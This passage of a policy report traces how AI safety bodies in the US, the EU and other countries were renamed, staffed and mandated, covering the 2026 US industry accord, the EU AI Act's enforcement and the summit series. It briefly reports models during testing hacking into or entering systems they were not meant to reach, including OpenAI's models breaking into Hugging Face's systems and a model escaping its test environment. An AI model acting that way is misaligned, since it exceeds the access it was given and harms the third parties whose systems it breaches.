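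The accord was an agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it is two pages long and describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive all the reports and make sure any problems get fixed.

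The companies also promised that their models would not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all recently disclosed that such incidents had occurred during testing. This brought a form of loss of control back into an official US document, 20 months after Trump revoked the order that had named it. But the companies are responsible for preventing it. The auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a report to CAISI or any other agency.

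Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance defended working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. By November the administration had not explained how it would check that companies were keeping their promises, according to the Associated Press.

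In early October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force has no statutory authority and that its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton may let the industry create its own body to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). CAISI already helps industry write voluntary standards, so such a body could become its partner or its rival.

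### Who runs the centre now

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after the September order. Its acting director in November was Arvind Raman, who has been director of NIST since 30 June and is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University. The Commerce Department had said in July that it expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

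In practice, authority has been moving to the White House. Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. Reuters reported this, citing The Information, which also said in October that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the two men. Budd's letter supports the account, since it is addressed to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied to Lutnick, who formally oversees NIST.

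A White House official said the move would fix coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might alter or bury findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. Britain's AISI gained a great deal from its access to Downing Street, but it has kept publishing, so outsiders can judge its work. CAISSI has come under closer political supervision while publishing less.

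The centre's budget is $10 million a year, the same as in March 2024. Since then it has gained new duties and agreements with more companies, and inflation has made the money worth less. NIST's page for the centre doesn't list a staff number. The Associated Press calls it "tiny" and mentions staff departures. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants to make it a permanent unit of NIST by law, according to MeriTalk.

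### Labels and functions

The 2026 renaming came with almost no changes to the centre's work, unlike the renaming of June 2025. Officials replaced "AI" with "SI" and made small edits to the text. In the 2025 text, reprinted by SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, CAISI was to work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory to help industry with standards. The current text refers only to "NIST staff".

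The big changes at the centre in 2026 came before it was renamed that autumn, and they are not apparent from the new name. Between April and September, the centre lost two directors, the White House took a share of its management, Trump gave the leading role in cyber testing to the NSA, and some reports stopped being published.

The Pentagon renamed its AI office for a more ordinary reason, a merger. It opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to speed up military use of AI, and in 2022 combined it with data and software teams to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The new office had a wider remit, but its main job was still adoption.

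| | Work or feature | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Continued under all three names |
| Inherited | Voluntary agreements with developers | Renegotiated, and extended to more companies in 2026 |
| Inherited | Joint testing with Britain's institute | Began in 2024 and continued with Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| Dropped | Compulsory reports on models above 10²⁶ operations | Ended in January 2025 |
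| Dropped | Loss of control as a named risk | Absent from the 2025 mandate; the 2026 accord leaves it to companies |
| Dropped | Standards for proving where AI-generated content came from | Absent from the 2025 mandate |
| Dropped | "Safety" and "fairness" in partner agreements | Removed in March 2025, according to Wired |
| Partly dropped | Public reports on models | Reports on leading models reportedly stopped in June 2026; some on Chinese models continued |
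| Added | Assessment of adversaries' models | In the mandate since June 2025 |
| Added | Opposition to foreign regulation | In the mandate since June 2025 |
| Added | Evaluation of AI that the government buys | Through an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency |
| Held elsewhere | Standards for testing AI for bias | A statutory duty of NIST as a whole |
| Held elsewhere | Classified cyber benchmarks | Led by the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency since June 2026 |
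| Never acquired | Statutory footing or power to compel developers | Obernolte's proposal would supply the footing |

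## The European Union: from ethics guidelines to the AI Office

In April 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps to enforce them, published an AI strategy with three aims: to increase investment in AI and its use by industry, to help workers whose jobs would change, and to create an ethical and legal framework. British ministers were combining adoption and ethics in much the same way that year. Unlike Britain and the US, the EU then turned its ethics advice into law that binds companies. It later added rules for frontier models to the same law.

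### The expert group and its red lines

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them to write ethics guidelines. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group. Its members came from companies such as Google, IBM and SAP, from universities, and from consumer and digital-rights groups. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, already funded research on catastrophic risks from AI.

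The guidelines, published in April 2019, set seven requirements for "trustworthy AI": human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. They were voluntary, and the group later added a self-assessment checklist. Like the seven characteristics NIST published four years later, the requirements mostly describe a well-run system in a particular use.

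Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, attacked the guidelines that month in the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, members from industry insisted on removing the phrase "red lines", and the published text refers only to "critical concerns".

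That is one member's account, but the guidelines' passage on long-term risk changed in a similar way between the two versions. In the December 2018 draft, the group discussed AGI that improves itself without supervision. In the final version, it kept a general paragraph on long-term concerns and moved AGI to a footnote, adding that many people thought such systems unrealistic. The EU's experts therefore considered a catastrophic-risk framing in 2018 and mostly dropped it.

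### The 2021 proposal

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It would ban uses of AI with "unacceptable" risk, regulate high-risk ones and put lighter duties on those with limited risk, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The banned uses included social scoring by public authorities, so one of the deleted red lines became a proposed ban within two years. The Act leaves out military AI, so it did not restore the red line on autonomous weapons.

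High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, marking exams, deciding who gets credit and helping the police. The Commission expected them to make up 5% to 15% of AI applications. Most of the expert group's requirements became duties for the companies that sell systems for these uses.

| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Closest duty for high-risk systems |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can monitor, overrule and stop it |
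| Technical robustness and safety | Reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Check the quality and origin of training data |
| Transparency | Give users instructions that explain what the system can and can't do |
| Fairness | Examine the training data for bias |
| Social and environmental well-being | None; voluntary codes of conduct only |
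| Accountability | Keep logs and documents, and show that the system meets the rules before selling it |

All these duties depend on what a system is for, which is why the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. A company selling software to rank CVs has to test it for bias in recruitment. But the developer of the language model it runs on may not know whether customers will use the model for recruitment, poetry or customer service. The proposal would have placed all the duties on the smaller company that built the recruitment product and none on the model's developer.

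### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Council, which represents the member states, first tried to exclude most general-purpose AI from the Act. A November 2021 draft covered a general-purpose system only if someone sold it for a regulated use. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, called this a loophole and campaigned to close it. By December 2022, the Council had accepted that some of the duties for high-risk systems should also apply to general-purpose systems, but left the details for later. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the ministers agreed on this position.

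Researchers who worked on present harms also wanted the rules to cover general-purpose AI. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, published a statement against exempting it. The signatories included Timnit Gebru, a well-known critic of the catastrophic-risk framing. Gebru and the Future of Life Institute disagreed about which dangers mattered most, but both wanted to place duties on the companies that trained the models.

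Parliament's version, adopted in June 2023, was closer to AI Now's view. It would have required developers of foundation models to reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and to publish a summary of copyrighted training material. It had no separate class for the most powerful models. The Spanish government proposed one in autumn 2023, while it was leading the Council's negotiations, in the same weeks as Britain's summit on frontier AI.

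In November the talks nearly failed. France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. France had a new AI company to protect, Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral. The three governments argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, which had been the Commission's approach in 2021. Parliament's negotiators replied that small European companies would then carry all the legal risk for faults in models they hadn't built.

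The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks that were partly about police use of facial recognition. Under the deal, all developers of general-purpose models must document their models and respect copyright. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ training operations, kept this second group small, which made the rules easier for France to accept.

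A developer that reaches the threshold, or knows it will, must tell the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is not dangerous enough for the stricter class, but the Commission can reject that argument. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the stricter duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A bank that adapts a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would take on those duties only if it used more than 10²⁵ operations itself, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

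The legal definition of systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk, covering large-scale effects on health, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples in the Act's explanatory text include help with weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, but also discrimination and disinformation. The negotiators had put the most powerful models in a stricter class without deciding whether it was mainly meant to prevent catastrophe or protect rights.

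### The AI Office

The Commission decided in January 2024 to create the AI Office and presented it as part of a package for European start-ups. TechRepublic's *What is the EU's AI Office?* cites support for start-ups and smaller companies as the reason for the decision. The office is inside the Commission's digital department and grew out of its directorate for AI and digital industry. Lucilla Sioli, who already ran the directorate, became the office's first head. The EU gave its frontier work to an existing team of civil servants whose experience was in research funding and industrial policy, while Britain hired a new team around a technology investor.

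When the office opened on 16 June 2024, one of its five units worked on safety. The others enforced the Act, funded research on AI and robotics, promoted innovation, and looked for uses that benefit society, such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, according to Digital Watch's *EU launches AI Office to regulate AI development*. The European Commission's *European AI Office* now lists a sixth unit, for health and life sciences.

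Hiring was slow. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the Commission had announced more than 140 staff for the opening. The office reached that number only about two years later. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* blamed low pay, slow procedures and pressure to represent all the member states. It also counted well over 100 responsibilities for the office, a lot for its size.

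In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Parliament that over 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). But in late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit at 36. Three days later the Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, ABC News, 2026). It is unclear whether those 38 were extra staff or largely the same team. In September eight think tanks asked the Commission to raise enforcement staff to 160 by 2030 and still gave the current number as 36 (*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, AI Founders, 2026).

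By any of these counts, the unit that enforces the rules has fewer technical staff than Britain's AISI, which has more than 100 but no legal powers. The office's starting budget was reportedly €46.5 million, which the Commission moved from existing programmes. That figure doesn't show the office's annual spending or how much goes to safety.

The office also relies on outsiders. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for help with testing for risks from weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation, as well as wider social risks, and for software to test AI agents. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, even one below the compute threshold. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A separate Advisory Forum represents companies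 and civil society. In November 2026 it elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital-rights group, as one of its two chairs (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The ethics and catastrophic-risk framings each have a formal place in the EU's system, but only the scientific panel can issue alerts about dangerous models.

### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties for general-purpose models briefly, and a developer could read "assess and mitigate systemic risks" in many ways. The Commission therefore asked independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to write a Code of Practice using comments from almost 1,000 participants. They published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk.

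A developer that signs the chapter first writes a framework for judging risk, including which results would be unacceptable. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, runs evaluations, compares the results with its limits and decides whether to go ahead. It must also add safeguards, protect the model's files from theft and send the AI Office a report. In many cases, outside evaluators must test the model as well. After a serious incident, the developer must send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The two-day deadline applies to disruption of critical infrastructure.

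The Code also covers who inside a company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who own it, and providing assurance. For example, the head of research might own the risk from a new model, while a safety team monitors it, internal auditors check that the process works, and a board committee oversees everyone. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, so it would not meet the commitment if its safety team lacked the chips to run its tests.

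Four systemic risks are compulsory subjects for every signatory:

- helping people make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large groups or of people who make important decisions

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the experts had made it optional, and some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act protested that this weakened the law. In the final Code, developers must consider whether a model could threaten fundamental rights on a large scale, but they need a full assessment only if they conclude that it could. This is the EU's closest parallel to Britain's removal of bias from AISI's work in February 2025, although a British minister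 announced that exclusion as policy, while EU law still counts threats to rights as systemic risks.

In July 2026 the Commission put rights back in its own list of risks, naming "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the Code's four, the Associated Press reported. A developer that has signed the Code could reasonably wonder how much testing for discrimination the AI Office now expects.

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that refuses still has to meet its duties under the Act and show how it does so by other means. Signing gives less legal protection than following an official EU standard, because only standards create a presumption that a company complies. The Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament.

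### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

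These powers took effect within days of OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the break-in from a company blog post, and he urged the AI Office to act more on its own initiative (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their stricter duties. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, these questions covered how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen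 did not name the companies. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, which meant that much of its first enforcement work concerned neither catastrophe nor discrimination.

On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the EU could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before. Regnier also described the Act as "fully enforced", but this was not true of the high-risk rules.

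In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the models that had entered other organisations' systems. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps in December, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). By 5 December it had not announced any proceedings, fined a developer or recalled a model.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine, up to a maximum of ten years. If a breach ended in September 2026 and the office took one of those steps in September 2030, it would have until September 2035 to impose a fine. The extra time would suit a small team with many companies to oversee, but it would do little about a dangerous model already in use, for which the office would need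 its power to order changes.

### The delay to the high-risk rules

The rules for recruitment, credit, education and policing were due to start on the same day as enforcement against the big developers, but the EU postponed them. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a "Digital Omnibus" to simplify digital law. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council gave final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

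| Rules | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses, such as social scoring | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Telling people when they are dealing with AI | August 2026 | In force |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | In force since 2 December 2026 |
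| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

The official reason was that preparations were behind schedule. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply, and by October 2026 they had published only one. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to 高.

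But the Commission also wanted to reduce the burden on European companies, and had been under heavy pressure to do so since Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU's competitiveness. Missing standards don't explain why it also withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, which would have helped people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the delay from the opposite position, that the high-risk rules are too demanding for companies. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because Brussels had only given itself more time. If Raposo is right, companies will face much the same duties 12 to 16 months later, so the delay is not a quiet repeal.

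### Addition or replacement

The EU added catastrophic risk to its ethics work. The seven requirements are still in the law, some of the bans that grew out of the red lines have applied since February 2025, and the AI Office now enforces bans on certain uses as well as the rules for models. During a reform they had presented as simplification, lawmakers also added a ban on sexual images made without consent. Britain and the US have no equivalent law, so a future government there could drop the ethics work without winning a vote.

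The argument that catastrophic risk has replaced ethics rests on what officials do before the Act's high-risk rules apply. The EU can already question OpenAI about a model that escaped its test environment, but someone unfairly rejected by recruitment software can't use the high-risk rules until December 2027. Older discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but they don't require the seller to test its software for bias in advance. The Code also dropped discrimination from its list of compulsory risks, a change that late standards and slow national authorities can't explain.

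The design of the law explains some of the difference in timing. A handful of companies train the most capable models, one office in Brussels supervises them, and a code that independent experts wrote in under a year was enough to start. The high-risk rules cover far more companies, need detailed standards and depend on authorities in 27 countries. Those rules would probably have been slower even if nobody in Brussels had worried about loss of control.

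The delay to the high-risk rules mostly helped adoption, and the Commission did not use it to move staff from work on bias to work on biological weapons. Adoption remains a large part of the EU's AI work. When the member states' AI Board met in November 2026, it first heard about a summit on applying AI and from a special envoy for industrial AI, and later discussed new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). If the EU postpones the high-risk rules again in 2027, the ethics duties will remain in law without protecting anyone, and it will be much harder to argue that the EU added catastrophic risk to its ethics work rather than replacing that work.

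| | Work or feature | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Six of the expert group's seven requirements | Became legal duties for high-risk systems |
| Inherited | Research funding and adoption programmes | Passed from the Commission's AI directorate to the AI Office |
| Dropped | Red line on AI that people can't control | Removed in 2019; loss of control returned as a systemic risk in the 2025 Code |
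| Dropped | Large-scale discrimination as a compulsory risk in the Code | In the 2024 draft, optional by March 2025 |
| Dropped | AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Postponed | High-risk rules | Now due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Added | Bans on certain uses | In force since February 2025, extended in December 2026 |
| Added | Stricter class for models with systemic risk | Agreed in December 2023 |
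| Added | Safety unit, scientific panel and outside testing contracts | Set up from 2024 |
| Added | Power to compel developers of general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026; no fines or recalls by 5 December |

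## Other countries, the summits and the international network

Between February 2024 and early 2026, eight more governments set up an AI safety institute or a similar body. Most of these bodies had far less money than Britain's AISI. The governments usually gave the work to people who were already promoting AI or trying to make it trustworthy, so adoption and ethics stayed more closely connected to the new testing work than they did in Britain.

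### How other governments housed the work

Canada and Australia created new bodies. Singapore, Japan and South Korea each gave the job to an existing organisation. In each of France, India and China, several existing institutions share the work under a common name.

| Approach | Country and start | Host | Host's earlier work | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New body | Canada, November 2024 | Federal industry department | Industry and research policy | C$50 million over five years, then another C$50 million in 2026 |
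| New body | Australia, early 2026 | Federal industry department | Industry and science policy | A$29.9 million |
| Existing organisation | Japan, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Cybersecurity and exams for IT workers | – |
| Existing organisation | Singapore, May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre | Privacy and data-sharing technology | S$50 million over five years for all the centre's work |
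| Existing organisation | South Korea, November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | State-funded technology research | US$1.8 million a year for research on AI-generated content |
| Coordination | France, January 2025 | Prime minister's defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | National security and industrial policy | – |
| Coordination | India, January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission | Computing power, start-ups and skills | Part of a programme worth about US$1.2 billion |
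| Coordination | China, February 2025 | An association of universities, laboratories and think tanks | Research and policy advice | – |

Canada is the clearest case of a government adding AI safety work without dropping its earlier AI work. Under the country's 2017 strategy, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) attracted and trained AI researchers, according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Canada set up an advisory council on AI in 2019. Ministers later founded the Canadian AI Safety Institute. CIFAR runs one of the institute's two research programmes, and the National Research Council runs the other.

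The institute's first budget was C$10 million a year, less than the American centre's US$10 million. It spreads this money over many subjects. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, lists projects on deepfakes, autonomous agents, fake evidence in the courts and AI that works badly for speakers of minority dialects. The institute also signed a C$1 million partnership with AISI on alignment. On its website, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute lists fraud, impersonation and systems that could "hinder human oversight" among the risks it studies. The Canadian institute pays for research on both bias and loss of control, whereas British ministers had told AISI not to focus on bias.

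The advisory council also continued. Mark Schaan, a senior official in the industry department, told MPs that the council had a subcommittee working on questions similar to the institute's, according to openparliament.ca.

In June 2026 the Canadian government published a new strategy that made safety the basis for AI adoption, arguing that people won't use technology they think is dangerous. It wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034. It also promised to protect vulnerable groups from biased algorithms and to certify trustworthy products. But a bill to regulate high-impact AI systems died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament, so Canada's work on bias depends more on grants and promises than on legal duties.

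Singapore came closest to simply giving an existing body a new title. In June 2022 it announced the Digital Trust Centre, which would work on privacy protection, trusted data sharing and digital identity, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board. The centre's S$50 million grant began that October, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The government designated the centre as the country's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre still lists the 2022 grant as its funding, but the grant also pays for research unrelated to AI safety, so it can't be treated as the institute's budget.

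The Singapore AI Safety Institute's work fits the centre's origins. It tests whether models behave fairly and safely in different languages, and it has worked with South Korea's institute to study whether AI agents leak data while doing routine office tasks. It also studies emotional dependence on AI and people's habit of letting AI think for them. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which is responsible for the institute, had already helped develop AI Verify, a toolkit for testing AI systems.

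AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported that IMDA announced a guide to testing agents and an accreditation scheme for testing firms in October 2026. CDEI had wanted accreditation for Britain's AI assurance market. IMDA is now using it partly because agents may access information without permission or take unintended actions. The scheme is therefore hard to assign to a single framing.

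Japan and South Korea set up their institutes as new offices within existing agencies. Japan's institute published an evaluation guide in September 2024 that covered fairness, privacy and explainability as well as security and misuse. South Korea chose Kim Myung-joo, an information-security professor who had led an AI ethics association, as its institute's first director, and planned for about 30 staff. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, names the institute. This gives it some statutory basis, which AISI and CAISSI lack, although the law permits but doesn't require the science minister to run an institute.

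The countries that chose coordination had very different priorities. France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) is not a separate legal entity. It links the national cybersecurity agency, the computing institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government team that analyses digital platforms. A defence secretariat helps steer it, so security was part of the design from the beginning. India built a hub for universities and other research bodies, and focused it on inclusion and on harms in Indian settings. Its early projects dealt with bias, privacy and deepfakes.

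China's association first appeared at the Paris summit in February 2025 and has mostly served as a contact for foreign institutes. China is not in the international network. It deals with Washington separately, and the two governments began a dialogue on AI around Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Germany's National Security Council decided only in June 2026 to create an AI Security Institute, amid public debate about whether criminals could use Anthropic's Mythos model against German banks. In September, four cities were competing to host it. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) argues that the location matters much less than the institute's mandate, its relations with other agencies and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk. The government had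 not settled these questions, but it had already chosen "security" for the name. The decision to create the institute also came from a national security body, whereas in Canada and Australia the industry department was in charge.

### The summits

The British taskforce started with adoption and moved to catastrophic risk. The summits that Britain began went the other way.

| Summit | What governments agreed | What companies promised |
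|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU recognised possible catastrophic harm from frontier AI | Several developers accepted government testing before release |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU made safety, innovation and inclusivity joint aims | 16 companies agreed to set limits on severe risks |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries backed inclusive and sustainable AI; the US and UK refused to sign | No new promise on frontier risk comparable to Seoul's |
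| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the US, UK and China, backed wider access to AI | Leading developers agreed to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages |

At Bletchley Park, governments including those of China and the US signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also listed fairness, bias and privacy among the problems to address, much as Sunak's government did when it launched the AI Safety Institute that week. The governments at the summit commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by Yoshua Bengio.

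In Seoul the hosts left "safety" out of the summit's title and gave innovation and inclusivity the same prominence as safety. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* found that the declaration mostly repeated what governments had said at Bletchley. The companies went further, agreeing to publish frameworks defining what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The promise was voluntary, and each company set its own limit.

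France treated its summit largely as a chance to attract investment, and President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in investment. The Canadian briefing describes Paris as placing "greater emphasis on supporting adoption and innovation". Britain and the US refused to sign the declaration, for different reasons. British officials thought it said too little about national security. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry and told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. Britain renamed its institute three days after the summit.

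Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes at the New Delhi summit, with others including skills, science and economic growth. The companies' promises there best show how far the agenda had moved. They covered data on how people use AI, which can help governments plan for changes in jobs, and testing in more languages, which can reveal that a safeguard works in English but fails in Telugu. Both are useful, but unlike the Seoul promise, neither commits a developer to hold back a dangerous model.

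By September 2026 the summit series had become a large meeting about development and investment, and leaders who were still worried about losing control of AI raised the subject elsewhere. That month the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN General Assembly, three days after Canada's AI minister had brought together like-minded ministers to discuss safety (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). Burnham chose the G20 for his own proposals.

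### The network before its renaming

The most lasting result of the Seoul summit was a plan to link the institutes in an international network. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders said they might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor safety incidents and build tests together. Germany and Italy signed but did not become founding members of the network. In September 2024, the US announced that Kenya would be the last founding member, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*.

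The network's ten members met in San Francisco in November 2024. They were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Some, including Australia, did not yet have an institute and were represented by another government office. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose research, testing, guidance and inclusion as its priorities. Its members wanted to understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions "in order to minimize harm".

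Their first joint projects had little to do with catastrophic risk. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* lists more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The concerns were sexual images of children, sexual images made without consent, fraud and impersonation.

That total mixes one-off grants with annual budgets. It includes only one of the four years of funding South Korea had promised, and including all four would bring it to about $16.7 million. Both totals include $3.8 million from USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration closed the following year.

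Experts from the US, British and Singaporean institutes also ran the network's first joint test, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages and whether it made things up when answering from a text it had been given. The main lesson was that small differences in how two teams run the same test can change the score.

On the same occasion, the US launched a separate taskforce to test models for risks in areas such as biological, chemical and nuclear security. Its members were all American agencies, including the NSA and the Pentagon. From the start, the network worked on testing methods while the US, its chair, kept the most sensitive testing within its own government.

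The network's members met again in Vancouver in July 2025 and decided on its priorities and governance. By then, its two leading members had both dropped the word "safety" from their own institutes' names.

### What the new name let members agree on

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The official reason for the change, given in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, was to keep the science of evaluation up with the technology. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

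The most likely reason the network dropped "safety" from its name is that members wanted to keep the US involved, though this is an inference, as no member has publicly given that reason. A wish to concentrate on measurement better explains why "measurement" was added than why "safety" was removed, since the network could have called itself a network for safety measurement. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and its mandate no longer covered safety in the broad sense of 2023. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said that CAISI took part to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Canada could hardly have put that in its own mandate, and the Trump administration would not have signed the mission statement of 2024.

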